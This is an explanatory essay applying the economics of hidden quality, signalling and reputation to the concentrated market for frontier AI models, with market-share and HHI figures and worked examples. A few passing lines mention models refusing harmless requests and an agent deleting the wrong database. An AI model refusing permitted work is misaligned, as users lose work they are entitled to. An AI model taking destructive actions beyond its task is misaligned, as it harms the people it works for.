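# How buyers can judge the safety of frontier AI when few suppliers sell it

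## What are buyers of frontier AI purchasing, from whom, and what can they not see?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models write software, answer questions, search documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies develop them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google receive most of what firms spend on access, followed by xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers. These suppliers know a good deal about how their models fail, but the people and organisations that buy from them know much less.

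Safety quality means how rarely and how mildly a model and the company running it cause harm through error, misuse or unauthorised action. Buyers can't see most of it. Economists have studied markets with hidden quality since the 1970s, mostly those for used cars, repairs, medical care and job applicants, and their results apply fairly well to AI with some adjustment. People arguing about AI markets often confuse the question of whether buyers can see safety quality with the question of whether suppliers would provide more of it if buyers could see it.

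### What changes hands

Buyers usually purchase access to a model, without getting a copy of it. The model runs on machines that the supplier or a cloud company controls. The buyer sends it requests and pays either a subscription or a price per token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. The supplier can change the model, the filters around it and the terms of use after the sale. With open-weight models, by contrast, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run their own copy, which nobody else will change.

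Consumers mostly use frontier models through chat applications, on terms they cannot negotiate, and pay nothing or a small monthly fee. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a figure of over 900 million ChatGPT users by early 2026. Firms with their own software developers connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them log every request and test the model on their own work. Other firms buy through an intermediary, which may be a cloud company that resells the model or the maker of an application built on it, such as a coding assistant or a contract-review tool. These firms may not know which model, or which version of it, they are using. Governments buy in all these ways, and they answer to citizens who never chose the supplier.

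Companies now buy more AI products than they build. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveys American companies each year, and its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) found that they bought products for 76 per cent of their AI uses, up from 53 per cent a year before, and built the rest. Individual employees, not purchasing departments, started 27 per cent of the spending on AI applications, or perhaps 40 per cent counting staff who pay with their own cards. A good part of the demand therefore comes from people whose job does not include asking about safety.

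Amelia Williams of the consultancy Trilateral Research, writing in Observer, argues that most purchasing departments lack the expertise to examine an AI system before they buy it, and that a few dominant providers can set terms and later change them without negotiating. Her firm advises companies on this problem, which is a reason for some caution, but the claim fits the way suppliers deliver the product.

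### What a buyer can observe, and when

Safety quality has three parts. The first is whether the product harms the buyer, for example by putting a wrong figure in a contract, leaking a customer file, or deleting the wrong database while acting as an agent (a model that plans and takes actions through software tools).

Harm to others falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the supplier. Job applicants over 40 have sued the software company Workday, alleging that its AI screening tool favoured younger candidates. Williams presents the alleged breach of age-discrimination law as fact. Whatever the outcome of the case, an employer using such a tool sees a list of plausible candidates but can't see from it why other people are missing. Harm to others also includes misuse, such as when another customer of the same supplier uses the model to write malicious software.

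The rest is the supplier's own conduct, which covers how it trains its models, how well it guards the parameters against theft, and what it lets unreleased models do on its internal systems. Williams gives a mild example from early 2026, when the code-hosting company GitHub changed its rules on training data and organisations on cheaper subscriptions found that their private data was being used to train AI models.

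Economists sort a product's qualities by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated search qualities, such as the cut of a dress, which a shopper can check before paying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna, which a shopper can judge only by using the product. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot fully judge even after use. Their example is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

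A frontier model is all of these. Price and speed are search qualities. Usefulness on the buyer's own tasks is an experience quality, though a free trial can let the buyer judge some of it before purchase. Safety quality divides roughly as follows.

| Part of safety quality | Visible before purchase | Visible after purchase | Rarely or never visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the buyer | Results of a trial; refusals; contract terms on liability | Frequent errors, outages, leaks that come to light | Rare failures; mistakes that nobody notices |
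| Harm to others | Published test results; rules on permitted use | Complaints, lawsuits, press reports | Misuse by other customers; harm that nobody traces to the model |
| The supplier's conduct | Published policies and commitments | Incidents that the supplier or outsiders disclose | Training practice, security of the parameters, internal use |

Harm to the buyer is an experience quality when it comes from common errors, which buyers discover by using the model. Rare failures are harder to rule out through use. If a model fails badly with probability *p* on each task, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To rule out a rate of one bad failure in every 10,000 tasks with 95 per cent confidence, a buyer therefore needs around 30,000 tasks without one, and must be sure of noticing a failure when it happens. A large company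 running agents all day could complete that many tasks, but a small one probably could not, and the count has to start again with the supplier's next model.

An open-weight model removes part of the problem, since the buyer can test the same version for as long as it likes. The buyer still cannot see how the developer trained the model.

Guardrails, the filters or trained habits that make a model refuse certain requests, are the safety feature buyers encounter most directly, and some buyers find them a nuisance. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some users of Anthropic's Claude balked at the guardrails on Fable 5, a powerful model the company released in June 2026. Refusals are also weak evidence of how safe a model is in other ways, since a model may turn away harmless requests and still leak data.

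Buyers do report caring about safety. In Menlo's 2024 survey (quoted in Willison 2024), organisations that moved to a new model most often named security and safety considerations as a motive (46 per cent), just ahead of price (44 per cent) and performance (42 per cent). That category combines data security with everything else that people call safety, and the motives buyers state may not be the ones they acted on. Taken at face value, though, the result suggests that buyers want safety but have trouble identifying it.

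### How hidden quality can drive out the safe supplier

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what may happen next with the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers know only the average quality, so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars decline it and leave the market, which lowers the average quality, and the price drops again. In this process, called adverse selection, good products leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones and will not pay more for them.

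In a hypothetical market, three suppliers offer AI models that look identical to buyers. A year's service costs the careless supplier $20,000 to provide, the middling one $50,000 and the safe one $80,000. A buyer who could tell them apart would value the services at $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000, so each sale would create a gain of $10,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. At that price the safe supplier would lose $20,000 on every sale, so it withdraws. Buyers can work this out, and will then pay at most $45,000, the average value of the two remaining services. That does not cover the middling supplier's costs, so it withdraws too. Only the careless supplier remains, selling at a price between $20,000 and $30,000. Two-thirds of the possible gains are lost, even though buyers would have paid enough to cover the cost of the better services if they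 could have identified them.

The market would not collapse if each of the buyer's valuations were 20 higher, because the average would then be 80, just enough to keep the safe supplier in. Adverse selection drives out safe suppliers when safety is expensive compared with what buyers gain from the service as a whole. For a firm that earns a great deal from a frontier model, that gain may be large enough to prevent the collapse.

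AI also differs from used cars in that a supplier decides every quarter how much to spend on safety, while a car's owner cannot choose how good the car is. A safe supplier therefore need not leave the market. It can stay and cut the safety spending that buyers cannot see, which economists call moral hazard, and put the money into capability, speed and lower prices. It can also keep spending, out of conviction or for fear of courts and regulators. Akerlof's argument identifies a pressure on hidden quality, but it does not show that any particular supplier has cut its safety spending.

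### When a signal works

A safe supplier would like to prove that it is safe. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence examined when such proof can succeed, using hiring as his example. Employers cannot see an applicant's ability, but they can see a degree. Even a degree that teaches nothing useful can reveal ability if it is harder for less able applicants to get.

A signal, in this sense, is an observable fact that should change a buyer's belief about hidden quality, because it is likelier for a safe supplier than for an unsafe one. Write Δ for the extra amount that buyers pay a supplier they believe to be safe, and *c* for the cost of sending the signal. The signal distinguishes the two suppliers when

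*c*(safe) < Δ < *c*(unsafe).

The safe supplier then gains by sending the signal and the unsafe one would lose by copying it, so buyers can tell them apart. Economists call this a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, both suppliers send the signal or neither does, so buyers learn nothing.

In the same small market without the middling supplier, suppose sellers charge the full value buyers place on the service, which is 90 if they believe it safe and 30 if they believe it careless. The premium Δ is then 60. Suppose also that passing an outside inspection costs the safe supplier 8 and the careless one 65, because the careless one must first repair its faults or hide them. The careless supplier will not spend 65 to gain 60, so only the safe supplier gets inspected, and buyers can tell the two apart. If the careless supplier could pass for 40, it would pay, and buyers could no longer tell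 which supplier was safe. They would again offer 60, the average value of the two services, and the safe supplier, with its costs of 80, could not sell. The inspection therefore helps buyers only if passing it would cost a careless supplier more than the premium.

In the same example, the safe supplier earns only 10 above its production cost, so it could not afford a proof that costs 12, however convincing the proof would be.

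Cheap talk is a statement that safe and unsafe suppliers can make equally easily, such as "Safety is our highest priority", so it doesn't help buyers tell them apart. An expensive advertising campaign also fails Spence's condition if both suppliers would pay the same price for it. Reputation and voluntary disclosure can also inform buyers, and how well they do so depends partly on the number of suppliers.

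### How concentrated is the market?

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*.

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than one whose leading firms are equal in size.

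The most recent shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published on 3 November. Anthropic receives 55 per cent of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is at least 4,067. If a single company held the remaining 5 per cent, the index would rise only to 4,092. Readers can repeat the calculation for earlier dates using Menlo's previous editions, including its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025).

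| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Three together | HHI (lowest to highest possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 69% | 2,693 to 3,654 |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% | 2,130 to 2,326 |
| November 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 95% | 4,067 to 4,092 |

(The lower figure treats the sellers without a stated share as tiny, and the higher one treats them as a single company. The mid-2025 row includes Meta's 9 per cent.)

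In the United States, a market counts as "highly concentrated" when its HHI is above 1,800, according to the Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* says this threshold was set in the 1982 merger guidelines and lasted until 2010. The 2010 guidelines raised it to 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines restored it to 1,800. Every HHI in the table is above 1,800, and the latest is more than double that. The thresholds are used to judge mergers, and a company breaks no law by selling in a market with a high HHI. A merger of firms with percentage shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so merging OpenAI and Google would add 2 × 31 × 9, or 558 points. The agencies treat an increase of 100 points as significant.

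It is less clear how far to trust the shares. The most widely circulated figure is 88 per cent for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. Williams repeats it in Observer as a share of "enterprise LLM usage" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model these companies sell) and gives no source. It is the sum of the November 2025 row, which comes from the report by Tully and colleagues. With the help of an independent research firm, they surveyed 495 American decision-makers at companies already using AI between 7 and 25 November 2025. Respondents said what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. The analysts weighted the answers by the size of each respondent's operation and compared them with published accounts, where these existed, to estimate dollars spent. So the 88 per cent is an estimate of American companies' spending, based on managers' reports of usage. It leaves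 out consumers and the rest of the world, and Menlo's spending totals also exclude model serving by cloud companies such as AWS and Azure, one of the main ways firms buy.

Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. The 2025 report marks the investment with an asterisk, and the web page for the 2026 edition has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market flotation, signed "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". This interest is a reason to check the ranking against a second source before relying on it, though it does not make the figures wrong.

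The 2026 edition used a similar method. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). A Russian summary, *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026), reports that the respondents were together responsible for more than $4 billion of spending, and that Menlo again combined their answers with public accounts and outside data. Some press accounts of this edition lead with a different figure, the three suppliers' 69 per cent share of all enterprise spending on deploying AI ($122.7 billion of $176.8 billion). That total includes applications that other companies sell. The three suppliers' share of spending on model APIs alone is 95 per cent.

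Other surveys disagree about who is ahead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another venture capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56 per cent of enterprise spending. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August 2026 poll in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for running agents: 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic. The spending figures show a highly concentrated market whichever company leads, since a share of 56 per cent contributes 3,136 points by itself. The agent platform figures give a much lower total, roughly 1,770 before the smaller platforms are added, which is close to the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. However, the poll counts each enterprise once, however much it spends, and a firm's choice of platform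 is not quite the same as its choice of model.

Measured concentration also depends on what counts as one supplier. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reproduces shares of generative AI spending for the end of 2023: 39 per cent for OpenAI, 30 per cent for Microsoft and 7 per cent for Google. Counted separately, the three companies contribute 2,470 points to the HHI. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and counting those two as one supplier raises the figure to 4,810. The higher figure is probably more relevant to a buyer worried about safety, because a fault in the shared model would reach customers of both companies. The HHI also doesn't account for ownership links between suppliers, such as the investment in Anthropic by Google's parent, Alphabet.

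### How long does a lead last?

A seller's market share at one moment is weak evidence of whether rivals could take it away. Economists call a market contestable when newcomers can enter and buyers can switch cheaply, so that even a large seller has to behave as if it had rivals. There is a fair amount of evidence that the frontier AI market is contestable, starting with the changes in share in the table. OpenAI fell from half the market to a quarter in about 18 months. Google tripled its share and then lost more than half of it within a year.

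The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, which plots each model's performance against its price and traces the frontier, the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a place there typically lasts only a few months. The number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period.

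A cheap, middling model can be on the frontier at its own price, so a buyer who needs the most capable model has fewer than eight developers to choose from. "Quality" in the OECD's index means performance on common industry benchmarks, so a supplier could hold its place while its models became less safe. The brief calls the market "highly oligopolistic". It warns that scarce chips, ties between cloud companies and developers, and selective access to the most capable models may let a few firms dominate. It also warns that security worries could raise switching costs by pushing buyers towards bundled products.

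Open-weight models are the other source of pressure. 岳 reports from Menlo's data that between September 2025 and September 2026 their share of American enterprises' tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. These changes are consistent because open-weight models cost on average $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed ones. Chinese models receive 89 per cent of the spending on open-weight models, with 61 per cent going to Moonshot's Kimi alone. Tully and colleagues report that a year earlier American enterprises were wary of Chinese models, which had about 1 per cent of total usage.

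Most large buyers are not tied to one supplier either. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85 per cent use OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent use Anthropic, so at least 40 per cent or so must use both. Williams argues that AI locks buyers in because models improve through contact with a customer's data and workflows. That may be true of a particular application a firm has built, but it is harder to reconcile with so many firms using both suppliers and with shares changing this fast.

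### Will the market concentrate further?

Korinek and Vipra expect the market to become concentrated, although in September 2024 they described fierce competition, with prices that barely covered the variable cost of running the models. They used a public leaderboard that scores models by human votes. Its scores implied that users would prefer the top model to the second about 52 per cent of the time, and to the fifth only 57 per cent of the time. A year earlier GPT-4 had no equal, but by then 14 companies had surpassed its original version. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

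They worry that economies of scale and scope may leave the market with fewer firms. Computing power, data and skilled staff are expensive, and a company that has paid for them can spread the expense over more users and products than a small rival can. The two dangers they single out are that the market tips towards one leader and that companies which own chips, clouds or applications use them to favour their own models.

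Goldstein and Salib, in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s Headnotes, deny that AI is a natural monopoly, a market in which one firm can produce the total output at a lower cost than two. They argue mainly against the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. They also list Korinek and Vipra among the authors whose analysis predates two developments that Goldstein and Salib consider decisive, DeepSeek's cheap open model and the turn to reinforcement learning.

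The paper's first argument is that a company can save most of the cost by accepting a slightly worse model, because performance rises only slowly with computing power. If a model's error falls with the 0.05 power of computing power, for instance, using a tenth of the computing power raises the error by about 12 per cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, whereas GPT-4, which V3 outperformed, had cost more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million omits the research behind V3. The paper replies that OpenAI's figure omits research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again.

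They also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, costs fall by only about 40 per cent in six months, which is not enough on its own to support their summary claim that a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later. For that claim to hold, followers must also keep learning from the leaders' methods, and leaders have a strong incentive to make that harder.

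The second argument is that the market is large enough that the fixed cost of training should not keep rivals out. In the example given, a billion dollars of training and perhaps five billion of running costs bring in more than ten billion of revenue. Menlo Ventures later estimated that the industry earns $1.70 of deployment revenue for every dollar spent developing models, which fits this argument less well because it makes development a substantial cost. However, that estimate includes spending by rivals that duplicate one another's work, and it leaves out what consumers pay.

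Third, Goldstein and Salib expect weak network effects, meaning that gaining users will do little to improve a company's model. Earlier writers feared that AI would improve with more users, as social networks do, because those users would supply more data. Goldstein and Salib answer that progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers. Engineers build those tasks, so a company with few users can build them too.

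If some market power develops, they would leave it alone for now, since the prospect of temporary profits encourages innovation. Their case is weaker for safety than for price. They acknowledge that quality is hard to measure directly and that courts sometimes look instead at barriers to entry and whether consumers have a choice. That substitute works for qualities that buyers notice, but a customer who cannot tell that a supplier has become careless has no reason to switch.

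The evidence since both works appeared does not settle the matter. The HHI calculated from Menlo's figures rose by nearly half in ten months, as Korinek and Vipra would have expected. Over roughly the same period, open-weight models almost doubled their share of usage, which is the fast following that Goldstein and Salib describe. The two trends concern different buyers. A firm whose work an open-weight model can do has a wide and growing choice of models. Goldstein and Salib list only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" as suppliers for a firm that needs the leading edge.

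## Does having few suppliers make safety easier or harder to judge?

Having few suppliers can make safety easier to judge in some ways and harder in others. High profits give a supplier more to lose if buyers catch it cutting safety, and outsiders can examine three companies more thoroughly than thirty. But buyers with few alternatives find it harder to leave, and a supplier with one or two close rivals may prefer not to disclose how safe its product is. Only one of the economic models below is about AI. The others describe markets such as clothing, household appliances or health care, so their assumptions need checking before anyone applies them to AI.

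### What a careless supplier stands to lose

Reputation is the most familiar reason for a seller to provide quality that buyers can't see before they pay. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when reputation is enough to make sellers provide it. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality, that managers put no value on honesty, and that when a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying from it.

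Even under these conditions, a firm that sells at cost will cheat, because it makes no profit from honest sales and cheating brings one period of extra profit. Buyers expect this and pay only for the minimum quality, which they can check. High quality survives only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future profits a firm would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also finds that high-quality goods must sell above cost, and he treats part of the premium as the return on building a reputation. Concentration can help, since a few suppliers can usually keep prices above cost more easily than many can.

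The buyers in Klein and Leffler's model are unusually well informed and unforgiving. Buyers of frontier AI may not notice a cut in safety, and some who notice will keep buying anyway. The following calculation illustrates how much this matters, but its numbers are not estimates for any real supplier.

Let *m* be the supplier's profit per period on a safe product, and *D* what it would save per period by cutting safety. Let *d* be the chance per period that buyers detect the cut, and *r* the discount factor, the value today of a dollar one period from now. If buyers detect the cut, a share *s* of them leave for good. The rest keep paying the same price, and the supplier keeps cutting safety for them.

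A supplier that stays safe earns *m* every period, which is worth *m*/(1 − *r*) in total. A supplier that cuts safety earns *m* + *D* until buyers find out, and (1 − *s*)(*m* + *D*) in every period after that. If *V* is the total value of cutting safety, then

*V* = *m* + *D* + *r*[(1 − *d*)*V* + *d*(1 − *s*)(*m* + *D*)/(1 − *r*)].

Solving for *V* gives

*V* = (*m* + *D*)/(1 − *r*) × [(1 − *r*) + *rd*(1 − *s*)] / [(1 − *r*) + *rd*].

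Staying safe pays when *m*/(1 − *r*) is at least *V*, which rearranges to

*m* ≥ *D*[(1 − *r*) + *rd*(1 − *s*)] / (*rds*).

With *D* = 1, *r* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, the supplier needs a margin of about 0.22 if every buyer leaves after a safety cut is detected. If only 30 per cent leave, it needs a margin of 3.07, about three times what it would save by cutting safety. The table gives the required margin for other values.

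| Chance of detection per period | All buyers leave | 60% leave | 30% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 1.04 | 3.07 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 2.52 | 6.04 |
| 1% | 11.1 | 19.2 | 39.4 |

The figures for partial departure depend heavily on the assumption that buyers who stay after first catching the supplier will never leave. If a further share *s* of the remaining buyers left each time they caught the supplier again, the condition would be *m* ≥ *D*(1 − *r*)/(*rds*), and the required margin in the top right cell would drop from 3.07 to 0.74.

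Fear of losing its reputation may not stop a supplier from cutting safety, even when buyers are good at detecting cuts. In the hypothetical market described earlier, the safe supplier would save $60,000 a year by cutting safety. If there is a 50 per cent chance of detection, and every buyer leaves once a cut is detected, the supplier needs a margin of about $13,300 to make staying safe worthwhile. It can charge at most $10,000 above cost, so cutting safety is more profitable. If buyers valued its service at $110,000 instead of $90,000, it could charge up to $30,000 above cost, and reputation would be enough to keep it safe.

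A supplier that earns a lot because its model is the most capable one available loses that profit when buyers leave, even if the profit didn't come from safety. This is perhaps the best argument that concentration at the frontier makes suppliers more careful. But it depends on suppliers actually making profits, and the thin margins that Korinek and Vipra found in 2024 suggest that a large market share doesn't guarantee them.

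### How quickly do buyers find out?

In the table, a low chance that poor safety is detected weakens a supplier's incentive to invest in safety as much as a low chance that buyers leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Much of the harm from poor safety is like this, including harm from misuse by other customers and from weak protection of a model's parameters. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro points out that reputation in general rewards quality only after a delay and so works imperfectly.

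Buyers may learn of faults sooner when there are few suppliers. In a footnote, Klein and Leffler drop the assumption that all buyers learn about cheating at once. The required premium then rises, but it rises less when firms are large, because a buyer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from the same firm and to have useful information about it. Someone will probably notice a fault sooner in a model with hundreds of millions of users than in one with a few thousand. This applies to faults that users can see, but a supplier's size doesn't help outsiders find out how it supervises the models it runs internally.

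*Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using a product. High-quality firms still attract more customers in the model, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. The model also shows that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality. This is somewhat encouraging for frontier AI, where fixed costs are very large, but the result requires buyers to have some idea of whether the product served them well.

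### Can buyers leave?

The share of buyers who leave depends on switching costs, the money, time or performance a buyer loses by changing supplier. A company may have to rewrite software, test the new model on its own work and retrain staff. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a 2024 article on Korinek and Vipra's research, warns that user inertia and the effort of learning a new system can lock customers in, but doesn't estimate the cost of switching.

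Suppose a buyer learns that its supplier's carelessness costs it $30,000 a year in expected losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, avoiding those losses permanently is worth $300,000, so the buyer should be willing to pay $200,000 to move to a careful supplier. But it can't see how safe the other suppliers are. If it thinks there is an even chance that the next one is just as careless, the expected gain from moving is only $150,000 and it should stay. A supplier can therefore keep buyers who know it is careless, because they can't tell whether its rivals are safer.

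Buyers have even less reason to switch suppliers because of harm to other people. And a firm that needs the most capable model may lose more by switching to a weaker one than it gains in safety.

Buyers need only one acceptable rival to make their threat to leave a supplier credible. *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2001) describes a market with two firms in which buyers discipline a firm by moving to its rival when the quality they experience is too low. That quality is only a noisy sign of how much the firm invested, so a careful firm can lose customers through bad luck. In AI, many large companies already pay for both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes moving work between them cheaper than starting with a new supplier.

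Concentration can raise profits and reduce the share of buyers who leave, so its net effect on reputation could go either way. Suppose a market becomes more concentrated, and a supplier's margin triples from 0.3 to 0.9 while the share of buyers who would leave falls from 100 to 60 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the margin required to give the supplier a reason to stay safe rises from 0.22 to 1.04. The supplier's higher margin now falls short of that requirement, so it loses the reason it had to stay safe.

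### When competition removes the premium

If reputation needs prices above cost, strong price competition might destroy it. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that it can. The condition in her model for keeping quality high is

*m* ≥ *D* × (1 − *r*)/*r* × (highest possible market share / expected market share),

which is the condition above with certain detection and every buyer leaving, multiplied by a measure of how much a firm's sales vary. A firm with unusually many customers this period has more to gain by cheating them all at once. With *r* = 0.9 and steady sales, the required margin is 0.11. If sales could be twice their expected level, it is 0.22.

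Kranton argues that this premium may not last. A firm that cheats by selling low quality as high saves the difference in production cost, whatever price it charges that period. Buyers can therefore believe a firm that cuts its price today and promises high quality, if it expects good profits later. The price cut wins customers, so every firm has a reason to try it, and the premium that supported quality disappears. This happens only if the firm can keep enough of the customers it wins. If they would soon leave, the firm would do better to cheat them now, so buyers should not trust its offer.

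Frontier suppliers have cut prices sharply, which makes Kranton's worry relevant, but they have also lost market share within months of gaining it, which weakens her argument. Her treatment of switching costs also differs from the illustration above. In her model, loyal or locked-in customers make a firm's sales steadier, which lowers the premium it needs. These customers do no harm because she assumes that every buyer leaves a firm that has ever sold low quality. When locked-in buyers stay with a careless supplier, switching costs also weaken their threat to leave.

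A moderate amount of competition may work best for keeping quality high. *Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) models a firm that can cut quality and rivals that cannot. Competition reduces the firm's profit from a good reputation, but it also makes losing that reputation more damaging, because dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival.

Suppose, in his formulas, that high quality is 1 and low quality is 0.75, that high quality costs 0.2 more per unit, and that the discount factor is 0.8. The firms' products are otherwise perfect substitutes. A monopolist will then cut quality, since it would lose only 12 per cent of its profit per period if it lost its reputation. A firm with four rivals would lose 53 per cent, and it keeps quality high, as do firms with one to three rivals. With five or more rivals, the firm cuts quality again because its good reputation earns too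 little to be worth protecting. Other numbers would give different limits.

Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, a few firms can sometimes sustain high quality when neither a monopoly nor a competitive market could. A firm that lowers its quality loses its reputation and also sets off a price war, because its rivals stop keeping their prices high. The quality that firms can sustain rises and then falls as the number of firms grows. On this view, three or four frontier suppliers might be close to the best number, but buyers would be relying on those suppliers not to compete hard on price, and the recent price cuts suggest that they do.

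### Are a few suppliers easier to compare?

Outsiders can examine each supplier in more depth when there are few of them. A testing organisation that can run 30 evaluations a year could test each of 30 suppliers once or each of three suppliers ten times. Records of use also build up faster for each supplier, provided buyers share them. Suppose the shared records show 300,000 tasks in a row without a bad failure, spread evenly over three suppliers. Each supplier then has 100,000 tasks without a bad failure, which rules out a failure rate above about one in 33,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If the same 300,000 tasks were spread over 30 suppliers, they would rule out only rates above about one in 3,300 for each.

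More suppliers give buyers more points of comparison, which can improve quality even when each comparison is unreliable. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models sellers who charge a fixed price and choose their quality, while the buyer sees a noisy signal of each seller's choice. The buyer takes the product with the best signal, sometimes only if that signal passes a threshold. A single seller can skimp on quality without losing the sale to a rival, so the buyer must sometimes reject its product to give it a reason not to. When there are more sellers, one that skimps is less likely to have the best signal. Depending on how informative the signals are, adding sellers either raises quality or lets the buyer accept offers more readily. If the signals are too noisy, no trade takes place however many sellers there are.

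Most of this benefit may come from the first few rivals. In one family of signals Wolitzky uses as an example, a seller's chance of having the best signal is proportional to a number that rises with its quality. If a seller lets that number drop to half its rivals' level, and the buyer always buys from the seller with the best signal, the seller's sales fall as follows.

| Number of sellers | Sales lost by the seller that skimps |
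|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 47% |

Going from ten suppliers to three barely weakens the penalty in this example, but going from two to one removes it. The result assumes that higher quality raises only the cost of each unit sold. Wolitzky notes that fixed costs have the opposite effect, because when there are many sellers, each has fewer sales to spread them over. Much spending on AI safety is fixed, including research and securing a model's parameters, so a market with many small suppliers could well provide less safety.

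His signals are also independent of one another, which may not be true for AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Errors correlate strongly across models in all three of its datasets. Models share more errors when they come from the same company, have the same base architecture or are similar in size, so a market with fewer companies should have more shared errors. However, more accurate models also share more errors, even across different companies and architectures. Another leading supplier may therefore add less variety than a buyer would hope.

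Two models will sometimes give the same wrong answer simply because almost any model is prone to it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this. It takes repeated answers from two models to difficult science questions and counts the pairings in which both give the same wrong answer. It then estimates the expected agreement from each model's error rate and from how often the other models in the study agree on a wrong answer. Agreement above that level suggests that the two models share a particular weakness.

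A buyer who checks one model against another can miss the mistakes they share. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and the buyer investigates whenever a second model disagrees. The buyer can catch 45 of the mistakes if the second model repeats 10 per cent of them, but only 20 if it repeats 60 per cent. The buyer can still tell which model makes more mistakes, because shared mistakes add the same number to each model's total, but will think both are safer than they are.

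These studies concern wrong answers to questions, and they don't establish that models also share a tendency to take unauthorised actions or leak data. There is some reason to suspect that they do, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures and that evidence of how well these work in the long term is limited. If a common measure has a flaw, buyers won't find it by comparing suppliers that all rely on that measure.

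### Why silence should reveal a careless supplier

Suppliers could save buyers much of this trouble by publishing evidence of how safe their AI is. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why suppliers might all do this without a law requiring it. Their argument is known as unravelling.

In a simple example, five suppliers have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay more for a higher score. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume each has the average score of 50. The suppliers with 70 and 90 gain by publishing, so they do. Buyers then expect an average of 30 from the other three, which gives the supplier with 50 a reason to publish. The average of the last two is 20, so the supplier with 30 publishes as well. Only the worst supplier has nothing to gain, and buyers can work out its score from its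 silence.

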